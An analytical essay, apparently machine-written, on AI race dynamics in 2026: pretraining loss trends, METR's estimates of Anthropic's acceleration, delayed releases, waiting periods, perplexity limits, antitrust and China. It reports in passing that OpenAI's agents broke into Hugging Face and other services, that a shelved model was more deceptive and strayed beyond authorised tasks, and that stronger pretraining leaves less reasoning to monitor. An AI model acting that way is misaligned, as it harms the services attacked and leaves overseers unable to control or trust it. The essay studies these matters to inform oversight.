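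On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published the pretraining loss of its models back to GPT-3.5. It had measured the loss on part of its own code, which it keeps out of the training data. Lockwood's *GPT 4.5* quotes OpenAI researchers who considered this code their best test because they knew it was not available elsewhere. Nobody outside OpenAI could have run the test, because the code is private.

Raschka explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given the first three words, the model assigns a probability to "chocolate" coming next. If that probability is 40%, the loss for that word is −ln(0.4), or about 0.92. The model's overall loss is the average of these losses over all the words, or pieces of words, in the test.

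Huxiu's *OpenAI首席科学家称深度学习研究或于2027年前后出现「雪崩式」加速* (2026) gives the losses as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, which correspond to typical probabilities of 37% and 40% for the correct next piece of text. When the loss reached about 0.76, a probability of 47%, OpenAI's models began to produce one new result after another on open mathematical problems. A rise from 40% to 47% would impress few people who didn't know about those results.

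*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. A fall of 0.05 would take more than two years at the first rate and less than four months at the second. OpenAI did not publish the figures until nine months after the change.

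Products had also given a misleading picture of pretraining before that. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, while OpenAI's models improved enormously through later stages of training. Loss can be just as misleading about products, and someone who watched only loss would have missed the arrival of reasoning models. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of overall capability.

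The sevenfold figure is uncertain. Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape is an artifact of how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits its test used little data. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI also changed how its models split text into pieces, and it may not have corrected for this. An uncorrected change could make the earlier decline look flatter than it was, and so exaggerate the contrast, but it would not explain a sharp fall in 2026.

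Careful outsiders could have guessed that OpenAI's pretraining had improved, though not by how much. In a LessWrong comment in *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that the timing matches what people already knew. OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, had described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming together. On gw's explanation, the fall is also less alarming, because OpenAI was catching up on delayed progress and can do that only once.

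### What companies do with their own models

When a developer uses a model inside the company, known as internal deployment, outsiders may not see how capable the model is or what it is doing. The developer might have thousands of copies test ideas for the next model, while a customer might only ask it to fix a program. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes forecaster Peter Wildeford's rough estimate that AI companies run their models with 10,000 times as much computing power as ordinary users do.

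The best outside evidence on internal deployment comes from METR, whose staff worked at Anthropic from August to October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the staff conducted about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test results, computing power and AI use. They estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the speedup, but considered that figure very uncertain.

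METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers could not check most of the reasoning. Anthropic's stated reason was to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". It was trying to avoid raising risk indirectly, but the redactions also made a potentially dangerous capability harder for everyone else to judge.

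Anthropic's earlier reports had been hard to judge too. METR (2026) reviewed one from February and concluded that its survey of employees provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because the sample was small and people are poor at estimating how much AI speeds them up. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the public in August that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. The private version of the report put the central estimate just below twofold and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low, so the public statement was defensible, but it sounded more reassuring than the private version.

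Wildeford argues that the acceleration is visible only if one counts unreleased models. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, nostalgebraist replies that public test scores already show Anthropic's models improving faster from late 2025. Progress in OpenAI's models had sped up by a similar amount in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, so nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic was getting the same benefit later. METR's own estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes models from all developers. Public scores may therefore be enough to show that Anthropic sped up, but not whether AI research assistants were the reason, which is what matters for the risk of losing control.

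### Why fame and danger may grow together

The opposing argument is that visible and dangerous capabilities usually improve together because both come from the same general model. A model that gets better at reasoning about code can use that skill to build a customer's website, break into a server or help design its successor. Safeguards can keep customers from using the dangerous capabilities, but the developer's employees may still have access to a version without safeguards.

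Visible products also pay for less visible work. Customers' subscriptions can help pay for an automated AI researcher even if none of those customers wants one. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that frontier companies' revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and had been growing at an annual rate of eightfold so far in 2026. More revenue pays for more computing power, which lets companies train better models and earn still more.

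The events of 2026 partly support this argument. Cyber abilities are the best example, since Mythos became famous for being dangerous. But Anthropic chose to announce the danger, and another developer might not have.

AI results in mathematics also became famous. In October, OpenAI released results on 372 of about 4,000 open problems it had given a model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model fully solved 63% of the 372 and solved special cases of another 27%, at a cost of very roughly $100 to $1,000 each. In November, Anthropic's mathematicians and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. According to Huxiu, the proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets computers check mathematics.

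A proof is rarely dangerous in itself, but the skills needed to produce one are also useful for more dangerous work. In *An Alien Mind*, published a month before the October results, Pachocki wrote that OpenAI could have made its models better at mathematics but had focused on automating AI research and alignment, which seemed more urgent. The proofs that amazed mathematicians were therefore partly a by-product of that work, which drew less attention.

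Some of those results also came from models the public could not use. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026) says the company disproved a well-known geometry conjecture of Paul Erdős while evaluating an unreleased model. Using a model only inside a company can therefore still produce results that impress the public, though it can also hide dangers.

Autonomous agents became widely known because of a failure. OpenAI's staff had seen early signs of the problem in May, but the public learned of it only after the Hugging Face break-in in July. If the agents had stayed inside OpenAI's own systems, the public might have heard about them much later.

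These examples can't show that dangerous capabilities usually become famous, because any that remained secret are missing from the list. They do show that publicity can lag well behind a capability. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models of 15 July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. The review came out on 5 November, nearly four months later. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from those models was low, so the delay probably did little harm, but a similar delay with a more dangerous model could do much more.

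By then, automated research was no longer obscure. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported METR's main finding to a general audience the same day. But the finding was a ratio describing speed, which is less likely to amaze or frighten readers than a chatbot they can try for themselves.

The way developers build AI may also keep some hazards hard to see. Pachocki writes that current methods generally improve easily measured abilities faster than ones that are hard to quantify. For example, it is easier for a company to show that a model solves more math problems than to show that it will behave well when nobody is watching. He adds that better pretraining lets models do more without writing out their reasoning, which gives OpenAI less to monitor. Pretraining improvements that lower a model's loss can therefore also increase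 hazard.

### Whether a harmless spectacle counts as a risk

In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano argues that RLHF, which trains models to do what people want, makes AI more useful without much increasing the abilities that could cause a catastrophe. Training a chatbot to answer politely, for example, doesn't teach it how to make a pathogen. He thinks RLHF affects risk mainly indirectly, through the investment that more useful AI attracts.

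That argument fits the RLHF of 2017 to 2022 better than the reinforcement learning of 2026. Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that this stage of training now teaches models to solve scientific problems and write code, as well as to be helpful and harmless. Huxiu reports that OpenAI's agents could complete 23% of two-to-four-hour tasks unaided in March 2026 and 46% in October. An agent that can work alone for hours is more useful, but also better at hacking or AI research.

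In his second argument, Christiano compares keeping AI less useful to opposing improvements to the tax code. He accepts that keeping taxes painful might make sense for someone who wants to lower the total tax burden. But he thinks it would probably backfire for someone who wants taxes to do less harm to society, because people would have to live with a worse tax code in the meantime. Likewise, deliberately keeping AI unhelpful would certainly make people worse off now, for the sake of a slowdown that might not happen.

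The analogy is persuasive if the main problem is how AI behaves, but less so if it is how quickly companies build more powerful AI. Someone with the second worry is like the person who wants lower taxes, for whom Christiano concedes the tactic might make sense. The analogy is also weaker because a more useful chatbot can bring in new developers, whereas a simpler tax form doesn't lead new governments to start collecting taxes.

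The analogy also does not show that every useful product should be made as visible as possible. Researchers can improve a model's behaviour without a high-profile launch, so one could accept Christiano's defence of RLHF and still object to ChatGPT's release.

Comparing a harmless but impressive product with a hidden dangerous capability requires measuring their effects on the same scale. Suppose, using invented figures, that a secret ability to help with biological weapons adds 0.1 percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe, and that each week by which AGI arrives sooner adds 0.01 points. The harmless product would then have to bring AGI forward by ten weeks to add as much risk. That is more than Christiano's estimate of one to four weeks for ChatGPT's release, but within Habryka's estimate of eight to sixteen. The comparison leaves out new developers and any protective response.

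A highly visible capability that poses little danger in itself should therefore count as increasing risk only if it changes what people do, and if the racing it causes adds more risk than the caution it causes removes. ChatGPT plausibly met the first condition because it surprised so many people. Another fluent chatbot in late 2026 would probably not meet it, however popular it became, because investors and governments already know such products exist.

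### What would show that visibility matters more

The most useful evidence would come from capabilities that differ in visibility but not in hazard. If rivals consistently trained larger models or cut safety testing after the more visible of two similar releases, that would be stronger evidence that visibility drives racing. ChatGPT and text-davinci-003 are such a pair, but they came out only two days apart, so reactions to them are hard to separate. The effect may also depend on who is impressed. In the comments on Christiano's post, Habryka guessed that the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 affected total AI investment more than the step from GPT-3.5 to ChatGPT. If he is right, impressing specialists may increase investment more than impressing the public.

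OpenAI's loss figures provide another test because the loss began falling sharply in February 2026, but competitors did not see the figures until November. Pachocki (2026) acknowledges in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that publishing them gives competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, but considers shared safety measures more urgent. If rivals now put much more computing power into pretraining than they had planned, the disclosure may have intensified the race. The first public response was more encouraging. Twelve days after the disclosure, Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve and offered to collaborate on shared measures for pacing, though a company that had decided to speed up would have had little reason to announce it.

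Accidents could also provide evidence. If most serious incidents came from developers that entered the field or rushed a release after a rival's demonstration, that would suggest that visibility was the larger problem. The Hugging Face break-in is evidence against this, since it began as a test of hacking ability at OpenAI, which was already at the frontier before ChatGPT. But it is a single case, and OpenAI might have tested its agents more carefully without competitors.

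All these comparisons require knowing when a capability first appeared inside a company, not just when the public heard of it. Kaplan notes that labs rarely share even their loss curves. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* reports that OpenAI has published figures on how much its researchers use coding agents, and that it thinks such disclosures should eventually be mandatory.

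## What delaying or withholding a release achieves

A developer that wants to limit the reaction to a powerful model has four main options. It can delay the model's release, release it quietly, announce it but give few people access, or delay training it. Each option interrupts the chain from demonstration to race at a different point and affects how soon the public learns that there is something to worry about.

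| Option | What it slows | What continues | Warning to the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delaying a release | Sales, and excitement among users and investors | Use inside the company; rivals' reactions to rumours | Comes later |
| Releasing quietly | Press coverage | Word of mouth; rivals' own tests of the model | Is weaker |
| Announcing but restricting access | Misuse, and copying from the model's answers | Excitement among rivals and investors | Comes at once |
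| Delaying training | The capability itself | Research into better methods; rivals' training | Depends on what the company says |

If OpenAI had held ChatGPT back, for example, investors would probably have stayed calm for longer, but so would governments.

### GPT-2's staged release

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a passage in fairly convincing English, but published only a small version. The company feared that people would use the full model to produce fake news and spam. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

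OpenAI delayed GPT-2's release mainly to reduce a direct risk. The delay gave outside researchers nearly nine months to study how people might misuse the model and how to detect text it had written. But it did not keep GPT-2 out of the news. Journalists reported that OpenAI had built an AI too dangerous to release, which made a fairly harmless model sound formidable. Anthropic's Mythos later drew even more attention while only a few dozen organisations could use it.

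Withholding GPT-2 also didn't stop others from building it, because OpenAI had described its approach in a paper. In August 2019 two recent computer science graduates released their own version, trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. Copying a frontier model now costs far more, so a similar delay would keep it from most people for longer, but the companies most likely to race could still afford to copy it.

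### The chatbot Anthropic held back

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in early 2022, before ChatGPT came out, and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. In a podcast interview reported by NDTV, Amodei said the company had worried that a release would "kick off an arms race" and leave too little time to build such systems safely. Anthropic released Claude in March 2023, after ChatGPT had already started the race. Amodei thought the delay had probably given the world a few more months and lost Anthropic the lead in consumer AI.

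Investors and the public did not react to Claude because Anthropic kept it private, but rumours of the project still reached OpenAI. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic vs. OpenAI* reports that OpenAI officials had at one point considered launching a chat assistant alongside GPT-4 in March 2023. In mid-November 2022, the rumours prompted Altman to tell staff to get a chatbot ready as quickly as possible. ChatGPT came out about two weeks later.

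The story relies largely on unnamed sources, so the link to Claude is unconfirmed, but it fits the earlier report that Altman hoped to beat a competitor to market. If the story is true, Anthropic's effect on the race depends on which alternative its decision is compared with. Holding Claude back delayed the boom by a few months compared with releasing it in mid-2022. But if Anthropic had never built Claude, or had kept it completely secret, OpenAI might have waited until March 2023, about 15 weeks longer.

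Anthropic also gave up a large market, and OpenAI took it. Other companies could reasonably conclude that restraint mostly helps less restrained competitors.

### Whether Anthropic promised to stay behind

Some people believed that holding Claude back was part of a lasting policy, and they were angry when Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus in March 2024 and presented it as better than its competitors' models. In *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, one critic claims that Anthropic's leaders repeatedly gave early investors and staff the impression that the company would not push the frontier and would release only "second-best" models. The critic says Anthropic then changed course without clearly admitting it.

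Others who had known Anthropic since its early days remembered only general remarks about thinking carefully before each release. According to one person who asked the company directly, it denied having a policy against releasing models well beyond the state of the art and said it believed Claude 3 was noticeably beyond the state of the art.

Anthropic wrote in March 2023 that it was releasing Claude now that the gap between Claude and the best public models was smaller. This described only one decision, but readers could easily have taken it for a rule. The evidence for an actual promise is mostly people's memories of private conversations. Anthropic's leaders probably gave some people this impression, but it seems less likely that they made a firm commitment.

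A company that releases only second-best models adds a competitor to the race, but it rarely shows the leader that something new is possible. If it releases the best model, it gives every rival a new target. Anthropic's safety policy at the time based release decisions on the harm a model itself could do, not on how rivals would respond.

### GPT-4 and the limits of a quiet launch

OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* reports that before releasing the model in March 2023, the company recruited forecasters with strong records in forecasting competitions to advise it on how to avoid speeding up the AI race. It asked them how changes to the launch, such as its timing, publicity and business model, would affect that risk. They predicted that waiting another six months would reduce it, as would a quieter launch than GPT-3's.

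OpenAI did not wait the extra six months, which would have put the release in September 2023. It had already spent six months on safety research and testing, partly because of acceleration risk. The launch was not especially quiet either, since OpenAI demonstrated GPT-4 in a livestream the same day. OpenAI kept the model's size and training methods secret, which made GPT-4 harder to copy but did not hide how capable it was.

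The company wrote that recent releases had shown the limits of quiet publicity, particularly when a capability is both new and easy to use. ChatGPT fits that description. Its launch was so understated that, according to an account Willison quotes, "low-key research preview" became a joke at OpenAI and employees put the phrase on laptop stickers. Text-davinci-003 stayed obscure partly because OpenAI said little about it, but also because it was of little use to anyone who couldn't program.

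Delaying GPT-4 by six months might have done more to slow the race, but less than it would have before ChatGPT. Google was already in a hurry, and Microsoft had put an early version of GPT-4 into Bing that February. A delay could also have postponed some efforts to reduce the risk, such as the open letter calling for a six-month pause, which came out about a week after GPT-4. OpenAI published no estimate of how much acceleration either change would have prevented, and described its forecasting methods as experimental.

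OpenAI also expected GPT-4's largest effect on other countries to be greater demand for competing products there. Waiting six months to release GPT-4 would have delayed that demand but not prevented it.

### Delays in 2026

By 2026 developers were worried about what their models did inside the company as well as after release. On 4 June Anthropic warned in a report, *When AI Builds Itself*, that AI might be able to design and train its own successors within two years, and called on the major laboratories to slow down or temporarily pause frontier research. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) pointed out that the company had reportedly filed to sell shares to the public days earlier, at a valuation approaching $1 trillion. The timing gave critics a reason to suspect marketing, though it doesn't show that the warning was insincere.

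Between OpenAI and Anthropic, OpenAI was the first to pause some of its training. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported in August that it did so after its agents broke into Hugging Face and four other services. Its largest planned reinforcement learning runs were still on hold, while smaller runs, tests and product work continued. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) added that OpenAI had found potentially critical cybersecurity risks in an upcoming model. Days earlier, Anthropic had said its safeguards were good enough for it to continue at the same pace.

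In September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) quoted OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, as saying that the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks.

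OpenAI shelved the earlier model and released a later one, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. This kept a badly behaved model away from customers, who had a fairly short wait for the later one. It probably did little to slow the race, since OpenAI went straight on to the next version. But it shows that a company under heavy competitive pressure will sometimes accept a delay when its own tests go badly.

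In September, Amodei argued that companies should improve their models more slowly, which he distinguished from halting training altogether. In his second essay, he announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) against theft and to improve its alignment. Amodei said that no safety or security incident had prompted the delay (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

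Rojas (2026) reports that Anthropic delayed pretraining its next frontier Claude model until January and moved more than 100 technical employees from work on more capable models to projects such as alignment. Amodei said that Anthropic would stop releasing new frontier models to the general public until its filters against misuse improved. It would also wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it in research on making future models more capable.

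These measures affect different groups. Under the last two, Anthropic's researchers could start using a new model to build its successor after two weeks, while the public might wait much longer to see the new model. This gap reduces misuse and excitement but also makes AI's progress harder for outsiders to judge.

Some readers doubted that the training delay was a real sacrifice. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose such a trick. The outside evaluators now working at Anthropic may be better able to check, because they can compare the company's computing plans with what it does.

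*AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) relays a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading after news of the delay. Many things can move a share price in one morning, and investors may have expected the delay to have little effect. But the rise suggests that a company can delay a training run without losing the funding for its next one.

### Why six weeks becomes two or three days

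Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial", because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, instead estimated how long the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities. Its model gives a median of only two to three days, which the group thinks is a slight underestimate (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*).

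Both claims can be true. Six weeks is a large part of one company's lead over another, but Anthropic delayed a training run without stopping research. Its staff can spend those weeks finding better training methods, improving existing models and using them to write code. When pretraining starts in January, the company can use what it has learned since November. Its main loss is that researchers will get the new model's help six weeks later.

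A rough calculation shows how small that loss can be. Suppose the new model would make research faster by a fraction g, and research otherwise continues at its old speed during the delay. Then

days lost = days of delay × g / (1 + g)

A 42-day delay sets research back 2 days if the new model makes research 5% faster, and about 3 days if it makes research 8% faster. The AI Futures Project's model is much more detailed, but these speedups would produce its estimate in this simple calculation.

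The true speedup could be larger. METR thought AI had caused most of the recent near-doubling in Anthropic's pace of progress, though several models contributed. If the next model made research 50% faster, the delay would set research back 14 days. Even if the model doubled the speed, the setback would be 21 days, half the length of the delay.

A *waiting period* before internal use has a larger effect because it applies to every new model, not just one. Amodei wants a law that initially sets this period at 60 to 90 days. Lifland estimates the effect on two milestones on the way to superintelligence. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's latest model to estimate the effect on superintelligence itself.

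| Waiting period for every new frontier model | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days (for a 60-day wait) |

Later milestones are delayed more because developers go through more waiting periods to reach them. The total delay is still modest, since research continues with the best model that has completed its wait, and that model is only slightly behind the newest one. Gould and Bostock point out that Amodei's proposals would not provide the extra year or two he hopes for.

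Critics have been harsher about the 14 days. The mathematician Olle Häggström had already compared Amodei's first essay to driving towards the Grand Canyon in thick fog and slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 50, when the driver ought to stop. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) decided that slowing to 85 would have been a fairer comparison. He assumes, optimistically, that AI would need six more generations once it was improving itself. Six 14-day waits would add 84 days, and only if all research stopped during each one.

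These estimates depend on a model of how AI speeds up research, and nobody can yet test what it predicts about later stages. The comparison between the measures is more reliable than the exact numbers. Delaying one training run while research continues will usually gain less time than limiting the use of every new model.

### When holding back works

Withholding a release achieves little if a rival is about to release the same thing. Anthropic's decision to keep Claude private stopped mattering once ChatGPT came out, and a copy of GPT-2 appeared after six months. Holding back therefore gains the most time for a developer with a long lead. It tends to achieve the least in close races, which are the most dangerous because companies are under the most pressure to cut corners.

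Withholding a model also fails if news of it gets out. A rival that has heard only a rumour may overestimate the model or hurry to beat its release, as OpenAI seems to have done with Claude. A model is harder to keep secret as more employees, testers and business partners see it. If a leak is likely, a careful announcement with restricted access may be better than silence, because defenders then learn of the danger at the same time as competitors.

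Withholding a model from customers will also do little to slow AI if the developer keeps using it to build the next one. This hardly mattered in 2022, because Claude could not do much AI research, but it matters far more now. The AI Futures Project has suggested allowing AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier. Developers would then usually release a model to the public before using it in their own research, whereas now they use it in research first. Outsiders would see new capabilities earlier, but an impressive release could still attract more competitors.

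annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, proposes a way to check such a rule. A developer would send an auditor a hash, which is a short fingerprint of the exact model, and could use that model only for safety testing until a fixed number of days had passed. The wait might start at 10 days and rise to 90. Training could continue in the meantime. Blocking it would encourage developers to test fewer intermediate versions, and would build up better methods that they could later use all at once.

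Finally, a delay only postpones the risks unless someone uses the time to reduce them. Anthropic studied Claude while holding it back, and OpenAI introduced stricter security and monitoring during its August pause. Anthropic also moved more than 100 people towards safety work, which may matter more than the six weeks themselves, especially if they stay there after January.

### Why companies want to slow down together

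A company can control how it uses its own time, but not what its rivals do. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post defended Anthropic's refusal to stop while its rivals continue by supposing that AI has an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic builds it quickly, but only a 60% chance if another company does. In that case, Anthropic would make a good outcome less likely by dropping out.

The argument is valid if the numbers are right, but every company has a motive to believe that it is the careful one. If three companies each believe this, all three will race, and at least two will be wrong. The argument also compares only two fast races. All three companies could agree that a slower race with a more than 80% chance of success would be better.

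The 1,171 employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing AI development. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown. Leo Gao, who works at OpenAI, commented that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". John Schulman, now chief scientist at Thinking Machines Lab, hoped that companies would start designing these tools voluntarily, before the government became involved.

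The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) summarised the objections. Critics called the statement naive about China and an attempt to obtain rules favouring large companies. They also accused the signatories of asking Washington to stop work that they could in theory stop themselves. Many signatories, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, could stop the work at their own companies, but none could stop the others, which was the problem they had described.

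*Coordinated Pausing*, a 2023 paper, suggests that a developer should pause certain work whenever its model fails a test for dangerous capabilities. Other developers would be notified and pause related work too, and all of them would resume only after studying the danger and putting adequate protections in place. The notification is a weak point, because rivals can also learn from it that the developer has made progress. Requiring them to pause as well would remove much of their chance to exploit that information.

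OpenAI's charter, which the GPT-4 system card quotes, contains an older, related commitment. It promises that if a safety-conscious project comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start helping. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". This could work if one careful developer had a clear lead, but it is much less useful when several companies are months apart and each doubts that the others are careful.

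### OpenAI's proposed limits

On 30 November 2026, the day of Amodei's second essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026) reports that Altman and Brockman would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

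Such an agreement needs a metric, and Pachocki suggested *perplexity*, which is another way of expressing pretraining loss. It is 2.718 raised to the power of the loss, so a loss of 0.91 corresponds to a perplexity of about 2.5 and a loss of 0.76 to about 2.1. As with loss, lower is better. An advantage of perplexity is that developers can measure it before turning a model into a product or using it for research.

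*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists four problems that Pachocki himself had raised. Companies' perplexity figures are hard to compare, perplexity doesn't directly show what a model can do, it misses progress made after pretraining, and nobody knows how low it can go. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could solve the first problem fairly easily by testing every company's models on the same text.

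They worry more about cheating. A company could train a very capable model that never used the letter Z. The model would give that letter a probability of zero, so its perplexity would be infinite on any text containing a Z. An auditor would notice a trick this crude, but might miss a subtler one or struggle to tell it from a sensible change in training. Auditors would therefore need access to training methods and data, not just a published score.

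Even a limit that companies followed honestly would create an overhang, because researchers would keep finding better training methods that the agreement stopped companies from using. If the limit ended, or one company broke it, capabilities could catch up quickly. Someone could also steal the unused methods and ignore the limit. Larsen and colleagues still favour the proposal, because an overhang would do more harm than good only if the faster progress later outweighed the time gained first. They would prefer the proposal to restrict the research too.

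Replying for Anthropic on 4 December, Kaplan argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game, and that limiting it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. His last point is the most serious objection to limiting only perplexity, since a company at the limit would put its effort into whatever the limit did not cover. Larsen and colleagues think today's pretrained models may already be good enough for later training to turn them into superhuman AI researchers.

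Anthropic and OpenAI both had their own interests, and a company will prefer a measure that restricts its competitors more than itself. But Kaplan's objections do not depend on those interests, because Pachocki and the AI Futures Project had found much the same weaknesses.

Limiting computing power for research would deal with more of them. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests requiring companies to spend at least 70% of their computing power on serving customers and 25% on safety research, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable. Companies would have to publish their safety research, so a company that disguised capabilities work as safety research would be giving it to competitors.

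This approach would slow research itself, which Anthropic's six-week delay does not, and would let companies keep earning money from existing models. But a fixed share would treat careful and reckless companies alike, and the AI Futures Project says most of the time gained would come at fairly low levels of capability, before extra time was most valuable. The group would prefer limits on each company's estimated risk, but it doubts that regulators could measure this well soon.

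### Whether an agreement would be legal

Competition law makes it risky for rival companies to agree to slow down, because a deal to hold back better products can look like a cartel, whatever its purpose. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that company leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, September 2026).

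Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver that would let companies discuss safety, while Altman had said that safety work did not have to wait for one. In November, the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* reported that most of the competition experts who responded opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

The lawsuit might discourage cooperation even if it fails. Executives who say in public that they would pause if their rivals did are giving those rivals useful information, and their lawyers may now advise them to keep quiet. A company can still delay its own training without consulting anyone. A law that set the same limit for every company would also largely avoid the problem, because the companies wouldn't need to make a deal. That is one reason Amodei's second essay concentrates on legislation.

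### The problem of China

An American law would not bind Chinese developers. Amodei rejects a full pause partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He estimates that the American lead is rarely more than six to twelve months. The 126-day slowdown that Gould and Bostock expect from a 60-day waiting period would fit within that lead, but a slowdown of several years would not.

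How much a slowdown would shrink the American lead depends on where Chinese progress comes from. The AI Futures Project argues that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too, because they would have weaker American models to learn from and less advanced methods to steal. The lead might shrink only a little if Chinese developers depend heavily on copying, but it would shrink by nearly a month for each month of American restraint if they make most of their own advances. Better security would help in either case, which is a good reason to use a delay to protect model weights, as Anthropic says it is doing.

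Amodei and the AI Futures Project disagree most about how much time is needed. Amodei believes that the right choices can make the risks very small, and he would pursue an agreement with China alongside American rules and export controls. Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, expects that making superintelligence safe would take many years of slower progress. Since the American lead is much shorter than that, he thinks an international agreement is probably essential.

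Lifland would therefore have the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, both to gain time and to show China that it was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If China seemed determined to race regardless, American developers would resume, but only as fast as necessary to stay ahead. If the talks failed, the United States would lose part of its lead because of the pause. But if it waited, the two countries would be negotiating with more capable AI and less time to agree on how to inspect each other's data centres.
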